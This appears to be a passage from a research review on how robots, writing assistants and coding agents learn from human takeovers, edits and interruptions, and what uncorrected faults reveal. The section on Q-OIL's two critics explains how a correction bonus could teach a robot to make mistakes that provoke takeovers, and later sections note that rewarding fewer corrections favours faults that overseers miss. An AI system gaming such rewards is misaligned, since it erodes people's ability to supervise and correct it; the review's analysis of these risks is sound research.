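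The robot is given neither $Q$ nor what the person expects of it. MILE assumes that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, under which the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between their log probabilities. This lets MILE train one network to act as the person would and another to represent what the person expects of the robot. Half of the training score depends on predicting when the person intervenes, and half on predicting what they do after taking control.

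In this report's terms, MILE treats $c$ as a fixed cost that does not grow with the size of the correction. It also assumes that a person who has taken over chooses actions without regard to effort. It therefore applies the effort-limited reading to the decision to step in, and something close to the literal reading to the actions that follow.

Nobody measured $c$, either. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, to keep simulated takeovers below 30% of the time. The values aren't comparable between tasks because the scale of the log-probabilities differs. Wang and Fitzgerald adapted the model to learn $c$ from corrections, but this estimate would also reflect inattention. For moderate faults, someone who often isn't looking resembles someone who is reluctant to take over. Very serious faults would distinguish the two, because under the model even a reluctant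 person would take over almost every time, whereas a person who looks half the time would catch only about half of the faults.

MILE matched or beat the other methods on four simulated tasks. But the simulated corrector used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage. A test with a real person and a real robot arm is more persuasive. After four rounds of three trajectories each, the arm put a block through a close-fitting hole 80% of the time, while other imitation methods improved little.

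Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm and tested whether the model could predict their takeovers. It did better than both a baseline that always predicted no takeover and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This partly answers Wang and colleagues' objection that MILE had not been checked against how people decide. However, the researchers did not vary the difficulty of taking over, so the study doesn't establish that $c$ represents effort. They also acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

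### When people stepped in, and how well they did

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) began *Q-OIL* with a pilot study of how people intervene. Eight participants with experience controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single time steps), of which people controlled about 40,000. The arm was learning by HIL-SERL, a method that stores the steps from takeovers with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience (*UniIntervene++*, 2026).

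Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference robot for each task so that they could judge the robot and the participants by the same standard. The reference robot's value function, $V^*$, estimates how close a situation is to success. Before a takeover, $V^*$ had usually levelled off or fallen, unlike at other times. Compared with the best action available, the robot's actions at takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. The pattern held for every participant and every task.

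The study's instructions may have contributed to this result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the instructions used similar words, participants were partly following them.

The pattern is also compatible with the effort-limited reading, in which people weigh benefit against effort, since waiting to see whether the robot recovers can save effort. It does count against models that evaluate one action at a time, such as MILE and RLIF's simulated corrector.

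The corrections were often poor. A typical action during a takeover left the arm about 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in complete human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than it was at the start.

Even the comparison reading, which assumes only that a correction is better than the action it replaced, fits these results poorly. By the reference robot's values, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. Some of the corrections that scored worse may be sensible steps in a different solution. A person who grasps an object from the left can score badly against a reference robot that learned to grasp it from the right, even if both would succeed. A correction may also help only after several steps, as with the two pushes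 needed to move the grocery bag.

### A bonus with two critics

Q-OIL, the learning method from this study, treats a takeover as a suggestion of what to try. The robot receives a reward when it completes the task, plus a small bonus, $b$, for each step the person took during a takeover. It also copies those steps, but with a low weight. If a correction is unhelpful, the task reward can lead the robot to something better.

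With ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus could teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to takeovers. A critic is the part of the program that estimates how much reward will follow an action, including rewards from later steps. If a mistake leads to a takeover, a single critic will add the bonuses from that takeover to the mistake's value. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-step takeover adds about 0.95, while completing the task is worth only 1.

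Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + r_{\text{bonus}} + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $r_{\text{bonus}}$ is $b$ during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, guides the robot's choices, but the value of the next situation comes from the task critic, which does not include the bonus. The bonus therefore adds $b$ to the value of an action during a takeover without raising the value of the mistake before it. In simulation, Q-OIL worked well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the version without separate critics got worse as the bonus increased.

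The reported gain in success is 10 to 50% over other learning methods given a similar, limited amount of practice. It mainly reflects faster learning, since the other methods might have caught up with more practice. On a real robot arm, the tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. One person supervised all the training, and each evaluation used 10 or 20 attempts, so a gap of 10 percentage points could be just one or two attempts.

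The clearest gains came when Q-OIL fine-tuned a large pretrained model for two-armed tasks. The main comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation but had no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the comparison method never did. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the other method. Training on the backpack task needed 17 takeovers instead of 36. Teegavarapu and colleagues call such reductions lower human effort, but they define effort as the share of steps under human control, not how tiring or difficult the takeovers were.

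### Whether a simulated corrector can replace people

Comparing learning methods takes many training runs, and few people can supervise them all. Simulated correctors can replace human supervisors but can favour the wrong method. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations, HG-DAgger looked better with a corrector that reacted to single bad actions, while HIL-SERL looked better with random takeovers. An arbitrary choice of simulated corrector could therefore determine which method a laboratory uses for its robots.

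They therefore built a corrector from the pilot data:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < d \\ \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule compares the present situation with the one $k$ steps earlier. A search for the values that best predicted human takeovers gave $k = 9$ and $d = -0.158$, and the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.38. The negative threshold makes the rule respond to a substantial loss of progress, although the researchers describe it as detecting stalled progress. If $V^*$ is $0.99^n$ with $n$ steps left, a fall from 0.60 to 0.44 means that the goal has gone from about 51 steps away to about 82, which is more like dropping an object than hesitating over it.

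As a predictor of individual takeovers, the rule is better than the alternatives but still weak:

| Simulated corrector | Human takeovers it predicted | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 61% | 18% |
| Single bad actions | 45% | 11% |
| Random | 8% | 8% |

The progress-based corrector did much better at ranking learning methods. Four people supervised robots that learned by six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the comparison with each of the three simulated correctors in place of the people. Only the progress-based corrector reproduced the human ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.0.

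A random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck. But it is weaker evidence than it would be for six unrelated methods, because three of them were versions of Q-OIL (the full method, one without copying, and one without the bonus). Two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time available, so their relative order means little. There were also only four supervisors, and a different group might have produced a different ranking.

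Fitting the rule to human data was reasonable, but it makes the test less independent. The researchers matched the simulated corrector's skill and the length of its takeovers to human data, and all the ranking tests used the same family of simulated tasks as the pilot. They describe both the data used to tune the rule and the data used to test its predictions as held out, but don't make clear whether the two sets were separate. The result is a good reason to prefer this corrector for similar tasks and supervisors, but it doesn't show that the rule would work for a warehouse worker watching several robots at once.

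### Does success support a method's account of people?

The methods differ in what they make of a fault that nobody corrects, and none of them estimates whether the person noticed it.

| Method | What an uncorrected fault counts as | Where the cost of stepping in appears |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | no evidence | nowhere |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | acceptable behaviour | nowhere explicit |
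| RLIF | the same as a good step | the simulated corrector's margin, $\delta$ |
| MILE | not bad enough to justify an intervention | $c$, set by hand |
| Q-OIL | whatever the task reward makes of it | nowhere |

Q-OIL's success is especially weak evidence about what corrections reveal. Its robot receives a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from the person. The corrections only help it find the goal sooner. HG-DAgger has no such reward, so comparing the two methods is also a poor test of how each interprets a takeover.

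Much of Q-OIL's advantage seems to come from tolerating bad corrections. Imitation methods did almost as well when simulated correctors always succeeded, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when the correctors succeeded only about half the time. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also allows for imperfect takeovers, and its method reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality. A robot can benefit from this tolerance without modeling why a correction was poor, such as whether the person was clumsy, misjudged the situation or wanted to save effort.

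Success is more informative when a method learns only from takeovers, as RLIF mostly does. Even so, RLIF produced some excellent robots from random takeovers in simulation. Making takeovers harder, as in the experiment suggested for the cup, would also test these methods. If people then let more faults pass, RLIF would tend to learn a more tolerant standard. If MILE's account is right, a higher value of $c$ should explain the missing takeovers, and the robot should still learn the same behaviour.

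## Studies of learning from edits to written text

People who use a writing assistant correct its text as part of their own work, so edits are far easier to collect than human takeovers of a robot. But there are several ways to train an assistant on the same edit, and each assumes something different about what the user meant.

### One edited sentence, four signals

Suppose an assistant drafts this sentence for an email to a customer:

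> Your order will ship on Tuesday, and we're happy to answer any questions.

The user changes it to:

> Your order will ship on Thursday, so please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions.

They cut the gushing opening, and they changed the day because a colleague had just told them about a delay. They left the "so", although the second half of the sentence doesn't follow from the first.

A program can use a literal reading of the edit and train the assistant to write the new sentence in the same situation. This teaches the assistant to keep the illogical "so". It also teaches the assistant to make things up, because it learns to write "Thursday" when nothing in its input mentions a delay.

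Under the comparison reading, the program records only that the user preferred the new sentence to the old one. It ignores the "so", but it can't determine whether the user wanted a shorter sentence, a plainer one or a later date.

The program can also score a draft by how many words the user changes, with a lower score being better. Here the user deleted eight words and replaced one, so the draft scores 9. A plain draft with the wrong day would have scored 1, and a gushing draft with the right day would have scored 8. Training on this score would favour the plain draft, even though the wrong day is the more serious fault.

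Finally, a language model can turn the edit into a stated rule, such as "prefers short, plain sentences", which the user can read and correct. However, this rule omits the date, and the user may not want it applied to a letter of condolence.

### Inferring a written preference

The use of stated rules goes back to *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In its framework, PRELUDE, an assistant guesses the user's preference, writes a text, and receives a penalty when the user edits it. The penalty is the edit distance between the draft and the final text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words).

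CIPHER infers a user's preferences from their edits. After a substantial edit, a language model compares the original and edited versions and describes the user's preferences in a short phrase. CIPHER stores the phrase with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their phrases into one description, and adds it to the assistant's prompt. It never retrains the assistant, so serving many users takes little computation.

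If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used, as though the user had confirmed it. CIPHER would store a wrong guess if the user was too busy to edit, and might use it again for similar documents.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with GPT-4 as both assistant and user. The simulated user's preferred style depended on the document's source, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and stories for young children for news articles. The assistant was not told the source. The table gives the total edit distance across 200 documents, averaged over three runs.

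| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred again from all edits each time | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

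CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. Using one preference for every summary was worse than not learning at all, probably because a style that suited one kind of document was wrong for the others.

For emails, only about a quarter of the documents CIPHER retrieved came from the same source as the new document, which is what random choice among four sources would give. Most of the improvement on emails therefore can't have come from matching preferences to contexts. The version of CIPHER with the lowest edit distance for emails, 8,391, was the least accurate of the four at identifying the user's preference. That ranking may not hold up, because results varied a lot between runs, but an assistant can evidently reduce editing without understanding the user much better.

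### How the simulated user decides to edit

GPT-4 simulates the user in two steps. It first answers yes or no to whether the text is good for someone with the given taste. If the answer is no, a second prompt asks it to revise the text to match that taste. Otherwise, the text stays as it is. Gao and colleagues added the first step because GPT-4 always made changes when asked only to edit, even if the text was already suitable.

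The yes-or-no question works a little like an intervention threshold, but it doesn't account for effort. The prompts don't mention time, difficulty or how many texts the user has already edited, so the simulation doesn't include fatigue. The simulated user may leave a fault because it misjudges the text or revises it badly, but never because fixing it would take too much work. The revision prompt also omits the source document, so GPT-4 can't check facts against it while editing.

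People appear to edit much less than the GPT-4 user does. Gao and colleagues gave three people 20 summaries, some by CIPHER and some by an assistant that knew the true preference, and told them which style to prefer. The total edit distance for CIPHER's summaries averaged 211 per person. If half of the summaries were CIPHER's, as the reported percentages imply, that is about 21 per summary, compared with 165 for the GPT-4 user. The comparison is rough because people may have seen summaries from late in a run, when CIPHER had improved.

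Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, made a more direct comparison using simpler learning methods. Participants adapted summaries for children's television or for busy managers. Both learning methods reduced editing after a single example when GPT-4o acted as the user, but putting recent edits in the prompt made no significant difference for the 30 human participants.

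Keeping a running list of preferences appeared to help, but Gröner and Chiou doubt this result. All eight people in that condition seem to have mostly cut sentences. The list also missed things that a person would have understood. One entry correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it gave no lengths, and later summaries did not get shorter. The children's summaries averaged 88 tokens after people edited them and 157 after GPT-4o did.

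Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 people who finished in under five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. Excluding them makes sense in a test of learning methods, and looser criteria did not materially change the conclusions. But these 34 people, more than half of the 64 who finished, are the most important cases for the effort-limited reading to explain.

### A theory of the editing user

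Misra and colleagues asked when an assistant can learn reliably from edits. They assume that users obey a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ideal assistant would write $y$. If the ideal assistant would write B four times as often as A, a user is four times as likely to turn draft A into B as to turn draft B into A.

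The equation can hold even if users are reluctant to edit. Rates of 40% and 10% satisfy it, and so do 4% and 1%. But users must be equally reluctant to make either edit, which is unlikely when one is much harder than the other. Suppose the ideal assistant would usually end a report with a summary. Deleting a summary takes a second, while writing one takes ten minutes, so users might add a missing summary 2% of the time and delete an existing one 5% of the time. If the assistant drafted reports with and without summaries equally often, it would learn from the comparisons to leave summaries out. Gröner and Chiou's participants mostly cut text, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

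The definition of the ideal assistant matters too:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the assistant that wrote the logged drafts, $c$ is the expected edit distance, and $\beta$ sets how close the ideal assistant must stay to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best draft is therefore roughly the one that users edit least. A fault that nobody corrects adds nothing to $c$, so this definition of the ideal assistant doesn't penalize it.

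Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of producing the ideal text. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing brings the assistant's output closer to the ideal. Suppose $D$ is the largest difference between the original and ideal assistants' probabilities of producing a text from any given set. After editing, this difference is at most $(1-\gamma)D$. For example, if $D = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, it is at most 0.4.

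Training on edited texts as targets has the same weakness. More data helps the assistant imitate the edited texts more closely, but it doesn't remove the bound's term proportional to $(1-\gamma)D$. If users nearly always finish their edits, with $\gamma = 0.9$, that term is only 0.05.

The bound for learning from preferences has no such leftover term. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, the number of edits it requires grows as

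$$\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate assistants, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and the formula omits factors that depend on the training settings. $C$ is large if the logged versions seldom differ in ways that separate good candidates from bad ones. The theory therefore favours preferences when users make only partial improvements but the logs cover the important differences.

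Learning from cost does not require the balance equation, since low edit cost is already the goal. It works best when the cost is simple to predict and the original assistant sometimes writes nearly ideal drafts. Misra and colleagues did not test this method because it was hard to implement.

They tested the others on the tasks from PRELUDE, with one language model as the assistant and another as the user. A "strong" simulated user made edits for every part of its preference, while a "weak" one made edits for only a random selection of those parts. The assistant learned from either a strong or a weak user but was always tested with a strong one. The table shows edit distance per word of the draft, so lower is better.

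| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both signals at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained assistants | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, training on target texts worked much less well for summaries when the user was weak. Training on preferences worked better than training on target texts with weak users, but for summaries with a strong user it was worse than no training. Assistants trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetitions before scoring.

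Training on both signals at once worked best for summaries. The last method trains separate assistants and chooses between them during use, favouring those whose output has needed little editing so far but still trying the others. Misra and colleagues emphasise that this method had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method. However, its gap was only slightly smaller than that of training on both signals at once (0.159 compared with 0.161), and it was not the best method in any column.

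The weak user is more like a person who leaves faults uncorrected than PRELUDE's user is, but it chooses what to ignore at random, so every part of its preference eventually appears in the edits. A real person may always skip whatever is hardest to fix, and the edits would then never show that preference. Edit distance also measured quality better than it would with real users, because a strong user did the final test.

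### When the user knows more than the assistant

Clinicians also make edits that software could only have guessed, like the change from Tuesday to Thursday. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which software had drafted a clinical note. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the software's inputs do not support. These additions may well be true, since the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

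The researchers could not publish those notes, so they built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small language models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each one to match the content and style of the clinician's own summary. Training on the raw edits made the models include more of what clinicians had written, but also made them less accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

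Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to identify unsupported additions and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. They judged the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. The model trained on filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the original model's in nine.

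GPT-5.5 was less successful at separating general improvements from personal taste. Its judgments matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, though the experts were unanimous on only 16. The filter also examines only what the editor changed, so an error that a clinician missed in the draft would remain in the training text. This problem appears smaller in the artificial data than it is, because GPT-5.5 was given the clinician's finished summary when it edited each draft.

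### What human editors miss and what they change needlessly

Research on machine translation provides better evidence about the errors editors miss, because annotators can compare the original, the machine's translation and the edited version. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, made this comparison for 24 scientific abstracts about language technology that both researchers in that field and a group of translators had edited.

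| What happened to the machine's text | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Error changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Error left as it was | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text changed acceptably | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text changed into an error | 33 | 26 |

The researchers left 19% of the machine's errors untouched, and the translators left 37%. Both groups also changed text that was already correct. Such changes made up 32% of the researchers' changes and 25% of the translators'. Some of them introduced new errors, and a program using the literal reading would learn those errors too.

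Across a larger set of abstracts, the researchers changed between 14% and 24% of the text, depending on the translation software, compared with 7% to 11% for the translators. Minder and colleagues suggest that translators have learned to make only necessary changes, or that they lacked the specialist knowledge to see the errors. Edit distance alone would make it seem that the translators had received much better drafts. The edits don't distinguish the first explanation, a higher threshold for editing, from the second, a lower attention rate. The study also had only four translators, and the researchers were often editing translations of their own work.

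*Correct Me If You Can* (2020) describes editors of translations missing mistakes in meaning because they were fixing more obvious problems elsewhere in the sentence. It also found editors changing translations that were already accurate and fluent.

Edit distance might not be zero even for a perfect draft. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), editors changed even human reference translations, though less than machine ones. Word overlap between the draft and the edited text, where 1 means no change, was 0.92 for the reference translations and averaged 0.78 for the machine translations.

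People who edit for style may also stop well short of how they would have written the text. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but by the researchers' measure the results were still closer to the AI's. Yet many participants felt that the edited text represented them. They may have been satisfied with it, or the draft may have influenced their idea of what they would have written.

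### What edit distance measures

Edit distance compares two finished texts, so it misses much of the work done between them. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that editing a machine translation took 0.54 keystrokes per source character, compared with 1.33 for translating from scratch. But 28% of the editing keystrokes only moved the cursor, and edit distance doesn't count those, or any reading and thinking. For this reason, *Time Is Effort* (2025) separates technical, cognitive and temporal effort, and work reviewed in *Translator2Vec* (2019) recommends editing time as a better indicator of cognitive effort.

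The amount of editing also depends on the editor's instructions. The linguists who edited translations for *LangMark* (2025) had to use as much of the machine's output as possible. Editors free to rewrite the same drafts would probably have produced larger edit distances.

Gröner and Chiou asked people to rate each summary before editing it, then compared the ratings with edit distance. People tended to edit a summary less when they had rated it higher, but the correlation was only −0.32, so a person's ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how much they edited.

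The lack of an edit is especially hard to interpret. Suppose half of an assistant's drafts are good, and users leave 90% of the good ones unchanged. If careful readers leave 10% of the poor drafts unchanged, an unedited draft has a 90% chance of being good. If hurried readers leave 60% of the poor drafts unchanged, the chance falls to 60%. The edit distance is zero in both cases. The same problem affects measures of how much agent-written code developers keep, and it becomes more serious when training rewards an assistant for needing fewer corrections.

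Someone who gives up can produce almost any edit distance. They may send the draft unchanged, delete it and start again, or write their own version in another program, where the assistant has no record of it. Timing can help, because someone who sends a long report after five seconds has not read it. But someone who sends it unchanged after ten minutes may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

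### Learning from follow-up messages

A user who doesn't want to edit a text can complain about it instead. Complaining takes about the same effort whether the fault is small or large. Typing "the middle section is muddled" takes a few seconds, while rewriting the section could take an hour. Follow-up messages might therefore reveal serious faults that users would never fix by hand.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to learn from these messages without first labelling them as praise or complaint. The model calculates the probability of each token in its answer twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio:

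$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is a token in the answer, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $o$ is the follow-up. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.4 to 0.1, $A_i$ is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. The signal can therefore show which part of the answer caused the complaint, which a total edit distance cannot do.

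The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 real conversations, selected from a collection that others had filtered for signs of feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answer quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. Unfiltered conversations produced smaller gains on both tests and slightly worse results in maths and coding.

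The method also adapted to individual tastes, but only in tests with simulated users. After 50 interactions, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. The same language model simulated the users and judged the answers, so this result has the same weakness as the tests of CIPHER.

A real user's follow-up isn't always a correction. Someone who asks for a more formal version of an email may have liked the first one and now need another for their manager, but the method would still make the informal words less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't separate honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

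The researchers had to leave out about 6,000 further conversations in the filtered collection because the user asked one question and never responded to the answer, which left no feedback to learn from. When a user changed the subject, the signal was usually close to zero and occasionally slightly positive, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and asks about something else would count as neutral or even mildly satisfied.

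## Records and surveys of people supervising software agents

Companies and researchers now have records of people supervising software agents in their own work. Unlike most participants in the robot and writing studies, these people chose their own goals, but this means researchers can't check an inferred goal against the real one. Most of the records come from coding agents, which read files, run commands and change programs on a developer's behalf. A turn starts with the developer's message and ends when the agent stops.

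### Supervising by approval or by interruption

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users under that arrangement. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

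Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which Anthropic attributes to a different way of supervising it. New users check each action before it happens, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. More interruptions therefore need not mean less satisfaction with the agent's work. A program that learned only from interruptions could wrongly infer that new users tolerate more faults, when they had stopped those faults at the permission prompt.

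Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions. They may have differed from typical newcomers from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably made fewer mistakes, so its users could intervene less without becoming more tolerant of them. To estimate tolerance from a count of corrections, a program would also need the number of mistakes and the number the person saw.

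### Why people step in

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

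The published list leaves about a third of the interruptions unexplained. In at least 14% of cases, the person apparently had no complaint and either had enough help already or wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves. RLIF, the robot-learning method that penalizes the step before each takeover, would treat these interruptions as evidence of a mistake. Someone who stops a slow agent may have no objection to its goal, and someone who changes the requirements may have been happy with the work until then. These percentages are rough because Claude inferred the reasons from the sessions and nobody asked the users.

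In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people carry out 20 web tasks each with an agent that they could pause or override. Participants stepped in to correct errors, free the agent when it was stuck, and deal with awkward page elements such as captchas. Some stopped it early to prevent a mistake, particularly in tasks where it had gone wrong before.

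Others discovered a preference only when the agent acted against it. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste without naming a brand, then object to the one the agent chose. The control-theory models, which assume a known goal, don't cover this kind of intervention.

Participants also supervised the agent in different ways. Some intervened often and took turns with the agent, while others stepped in briefly and handed control back. A third group rarely intervened, but usually finished the task themselves when they did. The remaining group never intervened, so Guo and colleagues had to exclude them when training models to predict interventions. A program trying to learn these people's goals would have only their instructions and the agent's uncorrected mistakes to learn from.

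Interventions were hard to predict even in the other groups. The best model scored 0.30 out of 1 at identifying them. It was correct on 85% of steps, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention.

Half of the tasks came from the researchers and half from the participants. People took an average of 1.6 steps themselves in an assigned task and 0.9 in one they had chosen. People may supervise more dutifully when somebody else sets the goal, or the assigned tasks may have been harder. The comparison is uncertain because the study's reported total of 1,476 human steps is about three times what these averages imply.

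*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). These percentages of people don't conflict with Anthropic's lower figures, which are percentages of interruptions.

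In the survey, 38% of developers said they choose to work without an agent when further guidance and correction would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Logged sessions therefore leave out some of the tasks that people expect to be hardest to correct, and a program that used those sessions to estimate the typical effort of a correction would probably underestimate it.

Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained 2%. If intervention thresholds vary in a similar way, a program can't safely use one developer's threshold to interpret another's lack of corrections.

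### Does keeping code mean approving of it?

SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions, lets researchers compare which code developers keep with how good that code is. Its September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions.

A small language model labeled 45.7% of Claude Code users' prompts as pushback, which includes changes of mind, such as deciding to skip the tests, as well as complaints about faults. The model agreed with human experts about whether a message was pushback in 79% of test cases. If the same error rate held throughout and every error went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

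Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to each line of code the agent wrote. The table covers sessions in which the agent wrote at least some of the code that the developer committed, or saved to the project's history. The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All these sessions | Developer and agent shared the writing | Agent wrote nearly everything |
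|---|---|---|---|
| The developer kept them | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent rewrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| The developer deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| The developer rewrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Developers deleted about eleven times as many lines as they rewrote. Deleting a line takes little effort but doesn't show what should replace it, so if corrections are read literally, only the rewritten lines provide new code to copy. Developers often ask the agent for a replacement instead of writing one, and the agent's own rewrites typically follow such requests.

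The researchers checked 100 deletions to see whether the code had survived elsewhere in a different form, and found that 92 had not reappeared in the commit at all.

When the agent wrote nearly everything, developers kept more of its code, but apparently not because the code was better. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security problems, found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything.

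Mixing human and agent code could account for some of this difference. If agents always introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines and people 0.12, shared commits would have a rate of 0.15 when agents had written about 9% of the lines. The published averages suggest that agents wrote roughly 40% of the code in a typical shared session, so mixing probably isn't the whole explanation. A few very large, mostly human-written commits could still lower the combined rate.

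The type of work could matter too, since some kinds of code have more opportunities for security flaws. One rule accounts for a third of the flaws Semgrep found. It flags build instructions that refer to outside software by a label, because someone could later attach that label to different software. Some developers may know about this risk and accept it.

Even with these reservations, the result is good evidence against using the share of code that developers keep as a measure of quality. It also makes it more plausible that the share was higher because developers checked the code less carefully, though it doesn't prove this. Developers pushed back at about the same rate however much of the code the agent wrote, so those who delegated nearly everything weren't simply passive. They may have tested the program without reading its code, which would reveal a broken button but not most security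 flaws.

Developers' accounts fit this explanation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

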